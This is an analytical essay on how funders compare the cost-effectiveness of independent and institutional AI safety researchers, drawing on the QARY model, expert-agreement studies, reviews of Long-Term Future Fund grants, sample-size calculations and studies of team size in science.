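| Scientist-equivalence | Value of an hour from this type of researcher, compared with a research scientist | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
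| Ability | Research ability compared with the machine learning average | 10 for an unusually productive researcher |
| Labour | Share of a full-time year spent on research | 1 for full time |
| Relevance | Value of an hour on this topic, compared with adversarial robustness | 10 for research on trojans |
| Productivity | Output compared with the person's own peak | About 0.5 halfway through a PhD |
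| Time discount | Value of later research compared with research now | Falls by 20% a year |
| Chance of staying | Probability that the person still works in AI | Falls over a career |

Scientist-equivalence and ability stay fixed, but the other terms can change over a career, so the Center adds up the product of all the terms over 60 years. It then subtracts the QARYs it would expect without the programme. The result already accounts for the counterfactual share, so a funder who multiplied by it again would count it twice.

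In the Center's simplest example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would do nothing relevant to safety:

10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million

This example leaves out the time discount. At a discount rate of 20% a year, 58 years of research starting two years from now are worth about 2.9 years today, so the result falls from 58 to 2.9 per $1 million. A funder who credits organisations with the people they train therefore has to decide how much to discount later research.

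The Center argues for a high discount on later research because new fields grow quickly, so an early contribution influences many more people. It considers even a 30% discount plausible. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models, so later research should count for more. They would give more credit for training researchers.

### How one year becomes 84

The Center compared its student programmes with two hypothetical grants, one for a research scientist and one for a PhD student. Both recipients stop doing research that has no relevance to safety and start studying trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later.

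| Grant | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

Some readers couldn't see how one year of work could be worth 84. In the comments, Oliver Z of the Center confirmed that most of it comes from two assumptions: the scientist has ten times the average ability, and trojans are ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Together these make the year worth 100. The time discount lowers the average value of research during that year to about 0.90, and the other terms account for a further 6% or so:

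10 × 10 × 0.90 × 0.94 = about 84

The PhD student has the same ability and works on the same topic, but has a scientist-equivalence of 0.1. A rough calculation in the comments uses 0.5 for productivity and 0.5 for the time discount over five years:

10 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 12.5

The full model uses more exact values and gives 8.7.

Per dollar, the scientist produces 4.8 times as much as the student. Ability and relevance are the same for both, so they can't explain the difference. The result depends most on the assumption that an hour of a student's work is worth 0.1 of an hour of a scientist's. If it were worth 0.48, the two grants would be equally cost-effective. If the hours were worth the same, the student would be about twice as cost-effective. Oliver Z defended the tenfold difference partly by saying that the average scientist probably has more than ten times as many citations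 as the average PhD student, so the problems with citations also affect this model.

The different lengths of the grants also favour the scientist. Paying the scientist for five years would give about 113 QARYs per $1 million, because later years count for less, and would reduce the gap from 4.8 to 3.2.

The totals are less certain than the ratio. One reader searched the published code for the assumed tenfold ability and found every ability setting equal to one. With average ability, the two grants would produce 8.4 and 0.87 QARYs, though the scientist's grant would still be 4.8 times as cost-effective as the other. The scientist's total of 84 QARYs also assumes that they would otherwise have worked on an irrelevant topic. If that topic were half as relevant as trojans, the gain would fall to 42.

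### How much more relevant is one topic than another?

The Center's relevance weights reflect its own views, and it acknowledges that other plausible weights could change a programme's result a thousandfold. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial check. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security, and 53 rated the areas they knew. They used a five-point scale to rate how much solving an area's problems would reduce severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives each area a score of up to 25.

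Defending against poisoned data and backdoors, the area closest to trojans, scored 14.06, and adversarial robustness scored 9.75, a ratio of 1.4. Using 1.4 instead of ten as the relevance of trojans would reduce the scientist's year from 84 QARYs to about 12. Only four people rated each area on each question.

But the survey can't show that the Center is wrong. Someone who thinks one area is ten times as valuable as another might tick "agree" for both. The scale compresses large differences, so the highest score in the survey was only 4.6 times the lowest.

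The size of these differences matters for independent research because theory scored poorly. Embedded agency, the study of how an agent can reason about a world it is part of, scored 10.96. Monitoring AI agents scored 19.70, or 1.8 times as much. Suppose an independent theorist costs $125,000 a year, an employee who works on monitoring costs $317,000 (2.5 times as much), and the two are otherwise equally productive. The theorist is more cost-effective if monitoring is 1.8 times as relevant, but the employee is about four times as cost-effective if monitoring is ten times as relevant.

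The QARY model doesn't settle the choice between independent and employed researchers either, because it has no separate category for independent researchers. Suppose the two people above work on the same topic and have the same ability. If a funder treats both as research scientists, the independent researcher is 2.5 times as cost-effective. If the funder gives the independent researcher a PhD student's weight of 0.1, the employee is about four times as cost-effective. Two funders can still use the model to find which assumption they disagree about.

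### What is an extra researcher worth?

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the field, asked people with experience in alignment, especially grantmaking, to compare things a funder could buy. His unit was one extra technical alignment researcher from a programme like MATS, of average rather than marginal quality. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, he reports that he kept 50 of 61 responses and excluded the rest, mostly because people had failed a comprehension question.

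In the median response, $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker was worth as much as eight extra researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. The answers varied widely, and Alexander recommended using them only as a very rough starting point. Separating respondents with policy experience from those with technical experience, or giving more weight to the respondents he trusted most, made little difference.

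The $125,000 figure happens to match the estimated cost of an independent research-year, but respondents were valuing the creation of a researcher, who then has to be paid. One reader asked whether to assume a whole career of work. If so, and the career lasts ten years, the figure comes to $12,500 a year on top of the researcher's pay.

Another reader compared the median answers, which implied that an academic was worth five typical technical researchers and that one extraordinary technical researcher was worth one and two-thirds new organisations. The reader thought a couple of the implied comparisons sounded very wrong, but didn't say which. Taken literally, the comparison with new organisations is a strong argument for funding exceptional individuals. Another commenter said that people who fit the survey's description of an extraordinary researcher could differ in impact by a factor of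 10,000 or more. The median is therefore little help in judging a particular applicant.

One of the other commenters pointed out that $100,000, Alexander's rounded figure, was four to five times the cost of adding a place at MATS, which seems to make MATS a bargain. Another replied that the extra graduate would be worse than the median one, and that most participants had already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field, some of it at other people's expense. The first answered that mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same applicants, so an extra place needn't go to a much weaker person. If the extra graduate were worth 80% of an average one, the value would still be about three to four times the cost of the place.

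Another objection was that the survey undervalued policy. Its answers implied that a five-point improvement in US AI policy was worth about $8.1 million, which one reader found extremely implausible, and Alexander mostly agreed. Someone who analysed the responses found that people who valued one kind of policy work tended to value other kinds, and the same was true of outreach and technical work. That suggests respondents weren't answering at random, but they could still be consistently wrong.

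### How far do experts agree?

If experts agreed about which research is valuable, a funder could ask a few of them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether experts agree about research proposals. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. An AI model had written the proposals from questions based mostly on real ones. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

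Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals together agreed 49% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% only when the first researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

The headline figure of 77% is Baig and colleagues' estimate of how often other researchers would prefer the same proposal in clear cases, the 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. A stricter method, which requires another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Experts can often recognise a large difference in quality, but most decisions near the funding threshold involve small differences. This is a problem for any fund whose managers score applications, as the Long-Term Future Fund's did.

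A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. Longer reading would probably have resolved some disagreements. In 17% of them, someone had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. But more time might not resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success.

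More judges would help with ordinary mistakes. Suppose each judge has the same probability p of choosing the better proposal, and their mistakes are independent. Two judges then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% implies that p, the chance that one judge is right, is about 0.62. A majority of three such judges would be right 68% of the time, and a majority of nine 78%. In practice, adding judges would help less than this, because people from the same research community share some assumptions.

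Finished work may be easier to judge than proposals. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* reports that human judges in a Stanford study of AI-written research ideas were 56.1% consistent. Reviewers of papers submitted to two large machine learning conferences were 66% and 71.9% consistent. Chance would be 50% in all three cases. The papers may also have varied more in quality than the ideas did, so the gap may not come entirely from seeing the results.

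Agreement also depends on the kind of research. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, ratings had a variance of 0.29 for detecting hidden capabilities in AI models, 2.56 for analysing features and circuits (a branch of interpretability), and 2.80 for building AI systems whose safety people can verify. Average scores for the last two areas hide a split between people who think the work is very promising and people who don't.

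Essays needn't be harder to judge than experiments. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated critiques of philosophical and other positions on scales from 0 to 1. The scales measured things like how central the disputed point was and how successfully the critique attacked it, rather than whether a conclusion was true. In a test with 52 critiques, each rater's first ratings, on a weighted combination of the scales, differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. After seven to eight hours of meetings and some written discussion, the differences were 0.06 to 0.07.

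After the raters discussed the critiques together, only three large disagreements remained. They could often agree on the strength of a critique even when they disagreed about its conclusion. Because of the discussion, their final ratings may overstate how much an outsider would agree. But the process is affordable, at about $92 per critique. At $150 an hour, eight hours of meetings for four raters cost $4,800.

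### Comparing like with like

A funder could start by comparing projects of the same kind, such as essays with essays and experiments with experiments. The sample should include every project that received money, since including only the successful ones would hide the cost of failures. Having nine judges each spend an hour on each of 40 projects would cost $54,000 at $150 an hour, less than half the cost of an independent research-year.

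The judges shouldn't know who did the work or where. Removing names and employers is easy, but writing style can still reveal the author. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique and found they could often tell when an AI model had written it. Access to an unreleased model would also reveal that someone worked at an AI company.

To compare experimental work, a funder could give everyone the same problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this to compare AI models with 24 human experts on eight machine learning tasks. Participants designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while an AI agent wrote the code without knowing whether it was working for a person or a model. Each participant had up to 40 hours of computing on one chip and 120 hours in total. *TasteVal* measured how much computing each participant needed to reach a given score, so a participant who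 reached an expert's score with half the computing counted as twice as good.

The same design could compare independent researchers with employees. If 12 of each worked for 40 hours at $150 an hour, their time would cost $144,000. Their chips would add about $4,000 at $4 an hour, and the coding agent would cost extra. The analysis would need a different baseline, because Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task, while a funder wants to know how the average researcher it could pay for would perform. The test also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be where independent researchers differ most from employees.

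Even a careful test may not show whether employees or independent researchers produce more per dollar. The best AI model in TasteVal was 2.3 times as good as the human baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Suppose a trial found the same advantage for employees who cost 2.5 times as much as independent researchers, and that being 2.3 times as good meant producing 2.3 times as much. Employees would then produce 0.92 times as much per dollar as independent researchers, with a range from 0.46 to 1.75. Four times as many tasks would narrow that range to roughly 0.6 to 1.3, which still includes equal output per dollar.

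## What have funders estimated, and how did past grants turn out?

Funders have had to choose between applicants without a controlled test to guide them. Their scores and the outcomes of their grants are the most direct evidence available on independent researchers. Most of the public record comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, which believed it made more small grants than any similar funder.

### How the fund scored applications

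The Long-Term Future Fund assigned each application to one manager, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). The fund raised it because it was getting more and better applications but less money.

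A score of zero was supposed to mean that a grant would do as much good as burning the money, and a negative score that it would do harm, but not all managers used the scale this way. One manager who suspected a grant was slightly harmful usually gave it a low positive score, so that more confident colleagues could outvote them. Another gave such grants a negative score and offered to change it. This difference could decide whether an application passed, even if the managers' opinions of it were the same. Suppose two managers score an application 4 and 3, and a third thinks it is slightly harmful. With a threshold of 2.5, the application fails if the third manager gives it −1, for an average of 2.0, and passes if they give it +1, for an average of 2.7.

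The number of scores per application also varied. According to one answer in Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, each application got two or three, and a manager added that grants close to the threshold tended to get more. But according to another answer, the fund was so overwhelmed that a single manager was evaluating the vast majority of grants, with a quick check by the chair.

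When managers scored grants, they were mostly trying to judge how likely each one was to reach the threshold, not its value per dollar, and they didn't score obvious cases precisely. A grant that scored 4 could therefore be slightly better than one that scored 3, or ten times better. Even if the fund published every score, comparing the average scores of individuals and organisations wouldn't show which achieved more per dollar.

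One manager guessed that the fund did explicit calculations for 5 to 20% of grants. Another had done such calculations for whole classes of grants, including grants to independent researchers, and then judged individual applications by rules of thumb. A third preferred to compare each application with a break-even grant, meaning one only just worth funding. If an application cost X times as much as the break-even grant, this manager asked whether C grants like it would be better than X × C break-even grants, choosing C so that both numbers were whole.

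For example, if the break-even grant costs $50,000 and an application asks for $75,000, X is 1.5. With C set to 2, the manager asks whether two grants like this one would be better than three break-even grants. This compares value per dollar without needing a unit of research output. A funder could also use it for an institutional post. At $317,000, Forethought's average cost per staff member, a post would have to be better than about six break-even grants. The answer still depends on the manager's impression of the post and the six grants.

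### Who was above the line

In August 2023 the fund published a list of invented grants, based on real applications, to show donors what more money would buy. Caleb Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring. He and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang combined them into fictional ones. The table shows one individual applicant from each level.

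| Money raised in six months | Who the fund could then afford | Grant | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Computer science PhD graduate studying how advanced models fail, working independently in a cheap area | $55,000 | 12 months |
| $1 million | Researcher with a machine learning PhD developing a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 | 12 months |
| $5 million | Recent master's graduate working on safety tests with a senior researcher | $75,000 | 9 months |
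| $7.5 million | Computer science PhD graduate whose earlier grant had no substantial results, moving to more theoretical work | $85,000 | 12 months |
| $10 million | Junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a well-known institution | $40,000 | 6 months |

The threshold of 2.9 fell between the $1 million and $5 million levels. The first two people would have got their grants, the third might have, and the last two would not have.

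The list doesn't rank independent work below institutional work. The person at the top works alone and the person at the bottom is affiliated with an institution, though the top level also includes $40,000 for four months of work by a senior contractor at a leading safety organisation. Experience seems to have mattered more than affiliation. The fund also said its short descriptions left out much of what managers knew about applicants, which had a large effect on real decisions.

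Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a top university who wants to do independent research. A mentor might be excited about the project while the fund's managers are not. He thought the median application of this kind would score a little below 2.5. Another manager said the main expected benefit of such a grant was the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the work they did during the grant. A review that counts only a grantee's first-year output would miss most of that benefit.

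By November 2023 the fund had a clearer idea of what it could afford, and it published fictionalized versions of the best applications it had recently turned down. One applicant had written several well-received posts on alignment and wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research. Another wanted $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models. This applicant's previous grant had been fairly successful, but its results were not in the top 5% of the past year's.

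A reader asked whether the fund could offer such people 20% less, which would raise their value per dollar by 25%. Managers did this fairly regularly, but many applicants had other options that made a 20% cut unattractive. Parikh was also thinking seriously about investigating what established organisations would do with extra money. He wanted to know whether the fund should keep supporting small projects or switch to larger ones, which he expected to take much less evaluation time per dollar.

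### What funders have estimated

One of the fund's managers estimated the value of an alignment researcher from the cost of employing one. He assumed that a researcher just worth funding costs about $100,000 a year and discounted future spending by 10% a year, so that paying for the research indefinitely is equivalent to a single donation of:

$100,000 / 0.10 = $1 million

He concluded that such a researcher's work was worth $1–2 million in donations made in 2028. He thought the work of a decent number of people would be worth ten times that, and the work of very few would be worth a hundred times that. Another answer gave a 90% range of $500,000 to $10 million.

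The $1 million figure is based on what the researcher costs, not on anything they have produced. It assumes that cost and the value of output are equal at the margin. The same method would value a $317,000 post at $3.2 million, so it can't help a funder choose between the researcher and the post.

Zhang guessed that the fund's marginal grants were at least as good per dollar as those of the other large funders of work on the long-term future. In 2023, while money was short, he expected them to be noticeably better than Open Philanthropy's. One manager roughly estimated that Open Philanthropy made about as many grants as the fund but gave 10 to 20 times as much in each, so Zhang was loosely comparing small grants with large ones. His view is weak evidence because he worked for the fund and was raising money for it. He called his answer low in rigour and wished that funders had detailed estimates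 and careful reviews of past grants.

Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, compared the Long-Term Future Fund with a fund run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. It found no clear reason to prefer either fund and recommended both. Its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, praises the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants and basic process but criticises its response times and its records of why it made grants. Each evaluation took about ten researcher-days, including planning and discussion.

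That recommendation has now lapsed. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the Transformative AI Fund has a new team and a different scope, so the old evaluation doesn't apply to it. Parikh gave a similar reason for closing the old fund instead of handing over its name. He thought its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, even a reliable success rate for the fund's independent researchers would partly measure how well its managers chose them, and donors who rely on other grantmakers might get better or worse results.

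There is no public ranking of alignment organisations by cost-effectiveness. Michaël Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety charities, like those GiveWell makes for global health charities. Michael Dickens replied that rough estimates were possible but would need made-up inputs, on which readers would disagree widely. He linked to one of his own, for a test of how AI models treat animals. Someone familiar with the project replied that the test had cost about a tenth of what Dickens had assumed, a correction that would by itself make its estimated value per dollar about ten times higher.

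Claire Zabel, who worked at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, added that AI safety changes too quickly for estimates to last. A kind of research can go out of fashion within a few years, while some of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years to complete. Austin Chen thought there were social reasons too. The field is small, so people hear about good work by word of mouth, and publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. He also thought large funders would gain little by publishing their analyses. Manifund has since published an analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, but Chen said in April 2026 that it had no others planned.

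Neel Nanda suggested estimating what an extra $1 million would achieve under a stated set of assumptions, with separate estimates for different views. That seems the most workable proposal. A donor who thinks alignment needs new theory and one who thinks it needs better monitoring could each use the estimate that matches their view.

### How the grants of 2018 and 2019 turned out

The best-known review of the fund's results is by an outside researcher. Nuño Sempere, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), looked at the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, which gave grantees at least two years to produce something. He searched Google and two forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, for each grantee, and followed up on some grants. He aimed for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest,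 and sorted the other 23 into five groups:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere summed this up as a success rate of 30 to 40%. Counting the first two groups as successes gives a higher rate, and the result depends heavily on the six grants about which he found little:

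| Treatment of the six unclear grants | Success rate by grant | Success rate by dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| Count them as successes | 74% | 76% |

The unclear grants averaged $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the others, so they affect the rate by dollar more than the rate by grant. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of information as a sign of failure, but he found that some recipients of the unclear grants had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

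This problem probably affects independent researchers more than organisations, which usually have a website and a reason to advertise their results. In a 2019 discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader noted that most of the fund's recent independent AI safety researchers had little or no online presence. The reader knew of only two exceptions, including Alexander Turner.

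When asked whether organisations or individuals had done better, Sempere said individuals had, but there weren't many organisations. He said most individuals doing research had visibly done well, and those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. He warned that he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed.

He didn't publish separate counts for individuals and organisations, but the sample can't have included many organisations. Most of the sample comes from the April 2019 round, which awarded $875,150 to 21 grantees according to EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019). One reader counted 20 grants for individuals' projects and three for organisations among the 23 that the managers first recommended in that round. If two out of three organisations succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from 9% to 99%.

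Sempere also judged each grant by whether it had achieved its stated purpose or something equally valuable. An individual who wrote the one essay they had promised could therefore rate higher than an organisation that promised ten good papers and produced six. His categories show how results compared with expectations, but not how much research each dollar bought.

Sempere published two evaluations as examples, but neither grant was for research, so they don't show how cost-effective research grants are. One was $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos, whose average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after allowing for Miles's other income. The other was $50,000 to keep a community centre in Moscow running, which it did until the centre could support itself. He kept the other evaluations private because bad reviews could hurt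 people who had taken reasonable risks, and he might be wrong.

His most useful finding may be that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did much better. If more of the individuals had such experience, that could explain their apparent advantage. Funders could also use prior work as a criterion for both groups, although a fund that applied it strictly would support only people who could afford to start without pay.

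Some readers used the review to criticise the fund, and one argued that the managers' hesitation about independent research didn't fit the evidence. A manager replied that almost no other funder had supported as many independent researchers, but that for some people working alone was a trap that wasted their talent. A colleague thought an independent researcher had received the fund's highest-rated grant.

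Readers also disagreed about whether the success rate was good. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, while another reader's first reaction was that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risks. Both reactions make sense, because a success rate doesn't measure how large the successes were. Out of 20 grants, 13 successes worth one unit each would total 13 units, while two successes worth 1 and 30 units would total 31. As one commenter pointed out, Sempere's results would be consistent with a single grant producing 99% of the value.

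The fund also changed a lot after the rounds he reviewed. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports that the fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023, and that many of its managers left during that period.

### Grants with nothing to show

*Review of Past Grants* (June 2024) is much less favourable. It criticises a $100,000 grant that the fund made in July 2022 to Lone Pine Games, a company that planned a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. Two years later, the company had produced little. The critic reported finding many other cases, some worse, including grants to independent researchers whose projects hadn't led to any published papers.

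Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the application, agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. The fund had approved it when money was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He also argued that most early-stage projects produce nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only two to five months of a competent software engineer's time at market rates.

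The fund required progress reports every six months but hadn't tied payments to results. Someone replying on the fund's behalf said it would probably tie them to results for a similar grant now, though agreeing on criteria could double the time needed to evaluate an application. The fund could demand money back for unsatisfactory progress, but was reluctant to unless both sides had agreed in advance on what counted as progress. In this case, it believed the recipient had worked the promised hours.

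The grant is poor evidence about independent researchers, because it went to a company and paid for a game. The broader complaint is more relevant, but the critic didn't publish a list of cases, and Parikh asked for one to check against internal reports. A lack of published papers is also a weak sign of failure in a field where many people publish on forums. Some of the grants probably failed, but without a complete list, nobody can say whether the failures made up a tenth of the fund's grants to independent researchers or half.

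Even a finished project can be hard to judge. Commenters on *Review of Past Grants* disagreed about the value of an earlier game in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The game had over 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One commenter knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it. Another, who knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through it, thought it had probably been worth more than $100,000.

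Several commenters wanted a proper review of the fund's grants, and the managers agreed. Habryka said better public reviews would be among his top priorities if he had more time. Parikh said the fund had already commissioned some work of this kind but was unhappy with the results. He wanted to try again, with separate reviews for areas such as technical AI safety and governance.

One commenter suggested spending 2% of grant money on an outside evaluator. Over the fund's whole history, 2% of its $35 million would be $700,000, or roughly $850 a grant. At $150 an hour, that would pay for less than six hours per grant, which is enough to contact a grantee and read some of their work, but probably not enough for several experts to discuss it.

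### The argument that organisations are scarce

The fund's successor is more interested in organisations. EA Funds expects donations to AI safety to grow very quickly, and cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give across all causes. Ransohoff expects much of the early money to fund efforts to make the transition to advanced AI go well. Most of that money would have to go to organisations that can hire people and run projects, and EA Funds thinks there are too few of them. The field has many training fellowships and courses but much less support for starting the organisations that would employ the people they train.

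Founders for new organisations are also scarce. EA Funds argues that more people would start organisations if doing so were less risky. Founders often face months of uncertain fundraising when they could take a safe job instead, and a first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a trial project happens. The Transformative AI Fund therefore plans to make many small grants early on.

This argument is mainly about how much money the field can use, not how much research a dollar buys. Suppose an independent researcher produces one unit of research for $125,000 and an institutional post produces two for $317,000. Independent researchers then produce 8 units per $1 million, compared with 6.3 for institutional posts. If only 100 independent researchers are worth funding, any money beyond $12.5 million has to go to organisations. A donor with $300,000 could still do better by funding individuals,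 but one with $300 million would need to fund organisations too.

The argument also supports some grants to individuals, because an organisation usually starts as one or two people with an idea. A $25,000 grant that leads to an organisation of 20 researchers could be worth far more than the same money spent on two months of research. But later donors pay for nearly all of those researchers' work, so the first grant should get credit only for the difference it made.

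EA Funds offers no results to support its view, and because it is asking for donations, it has a reason to present its niche as important. It started the Transformative AI Fund with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000. The fund only opened in August, so its first quarterly report can contain little about outcomes. If later reports listed results for individuals and organisations separately, readers could begin to compare the two, which Sempere's sample was too small to allow.

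### How many grants would it take?

Suppose the value of a portfolio comes mainly from rare hits, grants good enough to pay for many failures. A funder wants to know whether independent researchers and institutional posts have different hit rates, p₁ and p₂. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. The number of grants needed in each group is then approximately:

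n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. For hit rates of 5% and 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 = about 430

| Success rates in the two groups | Grants needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 45% and 85% | about 20 |
| 40% and 60% | about 95 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 2% and 4% | about 1,140 |

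The Long-Term Future Fund made about 820 grants in total, fewer than the 860 needed to tell a 5% success rate from a 10% one. Those grants also covered biosecurity, videos, travel and degrees, and relatively few went to organisations. If a reviewer could judge only 17 out of every 23 grants, as Sempere did, each of the two groups being compared would need about 580 grants. His whole sample was about the size of one group in the first row of the table, where one option succeeds almost twice as often as the other.

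A difference between 5% and 10% matters a great deal to a funder. With an independent research-year at $125,000, a post at $317,000 and hits of equal value, the cost of each hit would be:

| Hit rate per research-year | Independent researcher | Institutional post |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 million | $6.3 million |
| 10% | $1.25 million | $3.2 million |

A hit from a post costs about 1.3 times as much as one from an independent researcher if posts have the higher hit rate and independent researchers the lower, and five times as much if the rates are reversed. A funder who doesn't know which case is true has little basis for preferring either option on its record alone.

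The two groups contain different people, and larger samples wouldn't fix that. Organisations may hire the applicants with the best records, and their higher hit rate would then reflect whom they hire more than the value of an office and a manager. A reviewer could compare people with similar experience, but that would leave fewer grants in each comparison.

Funding 430 research-years of each kind would cost about $190 million. That is more than five times the Long-Term Future Fund's total grants, but less than a fifth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. A funder of that size could collect the data through grants it would make anyway, if it recorded the same information about every recipient and paid someone to check the results a few years later.

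## What do studies of other sciences show about individuals, teams and grant size?

Alignment has too few recorded grants to show whether independent researchers or employees produce more per dollar. Other sciences have far more data, including tens of millions of papers and over a million patents. The main studies each help estimate one part of the value-per-dollar formula: how much a research-year produces, how widely results vary, or how quickly returns fall as grants grow. They don't compare people living on grants with salaried researchers.

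### Do people working alone have more hits?

Singh and Fleming (2010), in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, argue that working alone leads to more failures and fewer breakthroughs, because colleagues in a team weed out bad ideas and have more knowledge to combine into something new. If Singh and Fleming are right, a funder looking for rare hits can't excuse a high failure rate among independent researchers by expecting more breakthroughs.

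Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, studied US patents from 1985 to 2009 (more than one million, according to Goizueta Business School's *Innovation*). They found that lone inventors were less likely than teams to achieve a breakthrough in patents for how something works, but had no clear disadvantage in patents for how something looks.

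Chan and colleagues think this is because a design is hard to split into parts that different people can work on. They tested the idea on the first kind of patent and found that lone inventors also did relatively better there when an invention was hard to divide, because coordinating then took teams more effort. Lone inventors who had collaborated before could even outperform teams on such inventions.

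Some alignment work is easy to divide. One person can write test questions for a model while another builds the software that runs them. Work on a theory of how an agent should reason about itself is harder to divide. The patent results therefore somewhat support paying theorists to work alone, especially if they have already spent time in a research group.

These results measure the chance that an invention is a breakthrough, not the number of breakthroughs per research-year. If a team's invention is twice as likely to be a breakthrough as a lone inventor's but takes three times as much labour, the lone inventor produces 1.5 times as many breakthroughs per research-year.

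### Small and large teams

The best-known study of team size is *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), which analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version published in *Nature* in 2019 used 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

Papers with one author were as likely as papers with five to be among the 5% most cited. Papers with ten authors were 50% more likely. The data don't include how long anyone worked on a paper, but a five-author paper probably takes more total work than a solo one, and if so it yields fewer hits per research-year. If a ten-author paper takes three times as much work as a solo one, it yields half as many:

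1.5 / 3 = 0.5

Wu and colleagues are better known for their claim about the kind of work that teams produce. They measured whether a paper displaced earlier research or built on it, using a disruption index:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both and 60 cite only the references, D is 0.2. A D near 1 means later researchers stopped citing the older work, and a D near −1 means they nearly always cited both.

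In one study, solo papers were 72% more likely than five-author papers to be among the 5% most disruptive. About two thirds of the effect of team size remained among papers by the same person, controlling for subject, so differences between the people who choose small teams don't fully explain it. Small teams' work also tended to take longer to attract attention.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) argue that most of this result comes from the index itself. Larger teams cite more references. In the example above, a longer reference list might move 10 papers from F to B, because they happen to cite one of the added references, and add another 100 papers to R. D would fall from 0.2 to zero even though the paper's contribution was the same.

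They randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until reference lists were about the same length for every team size, and disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index was also much better at distinguishing prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones.

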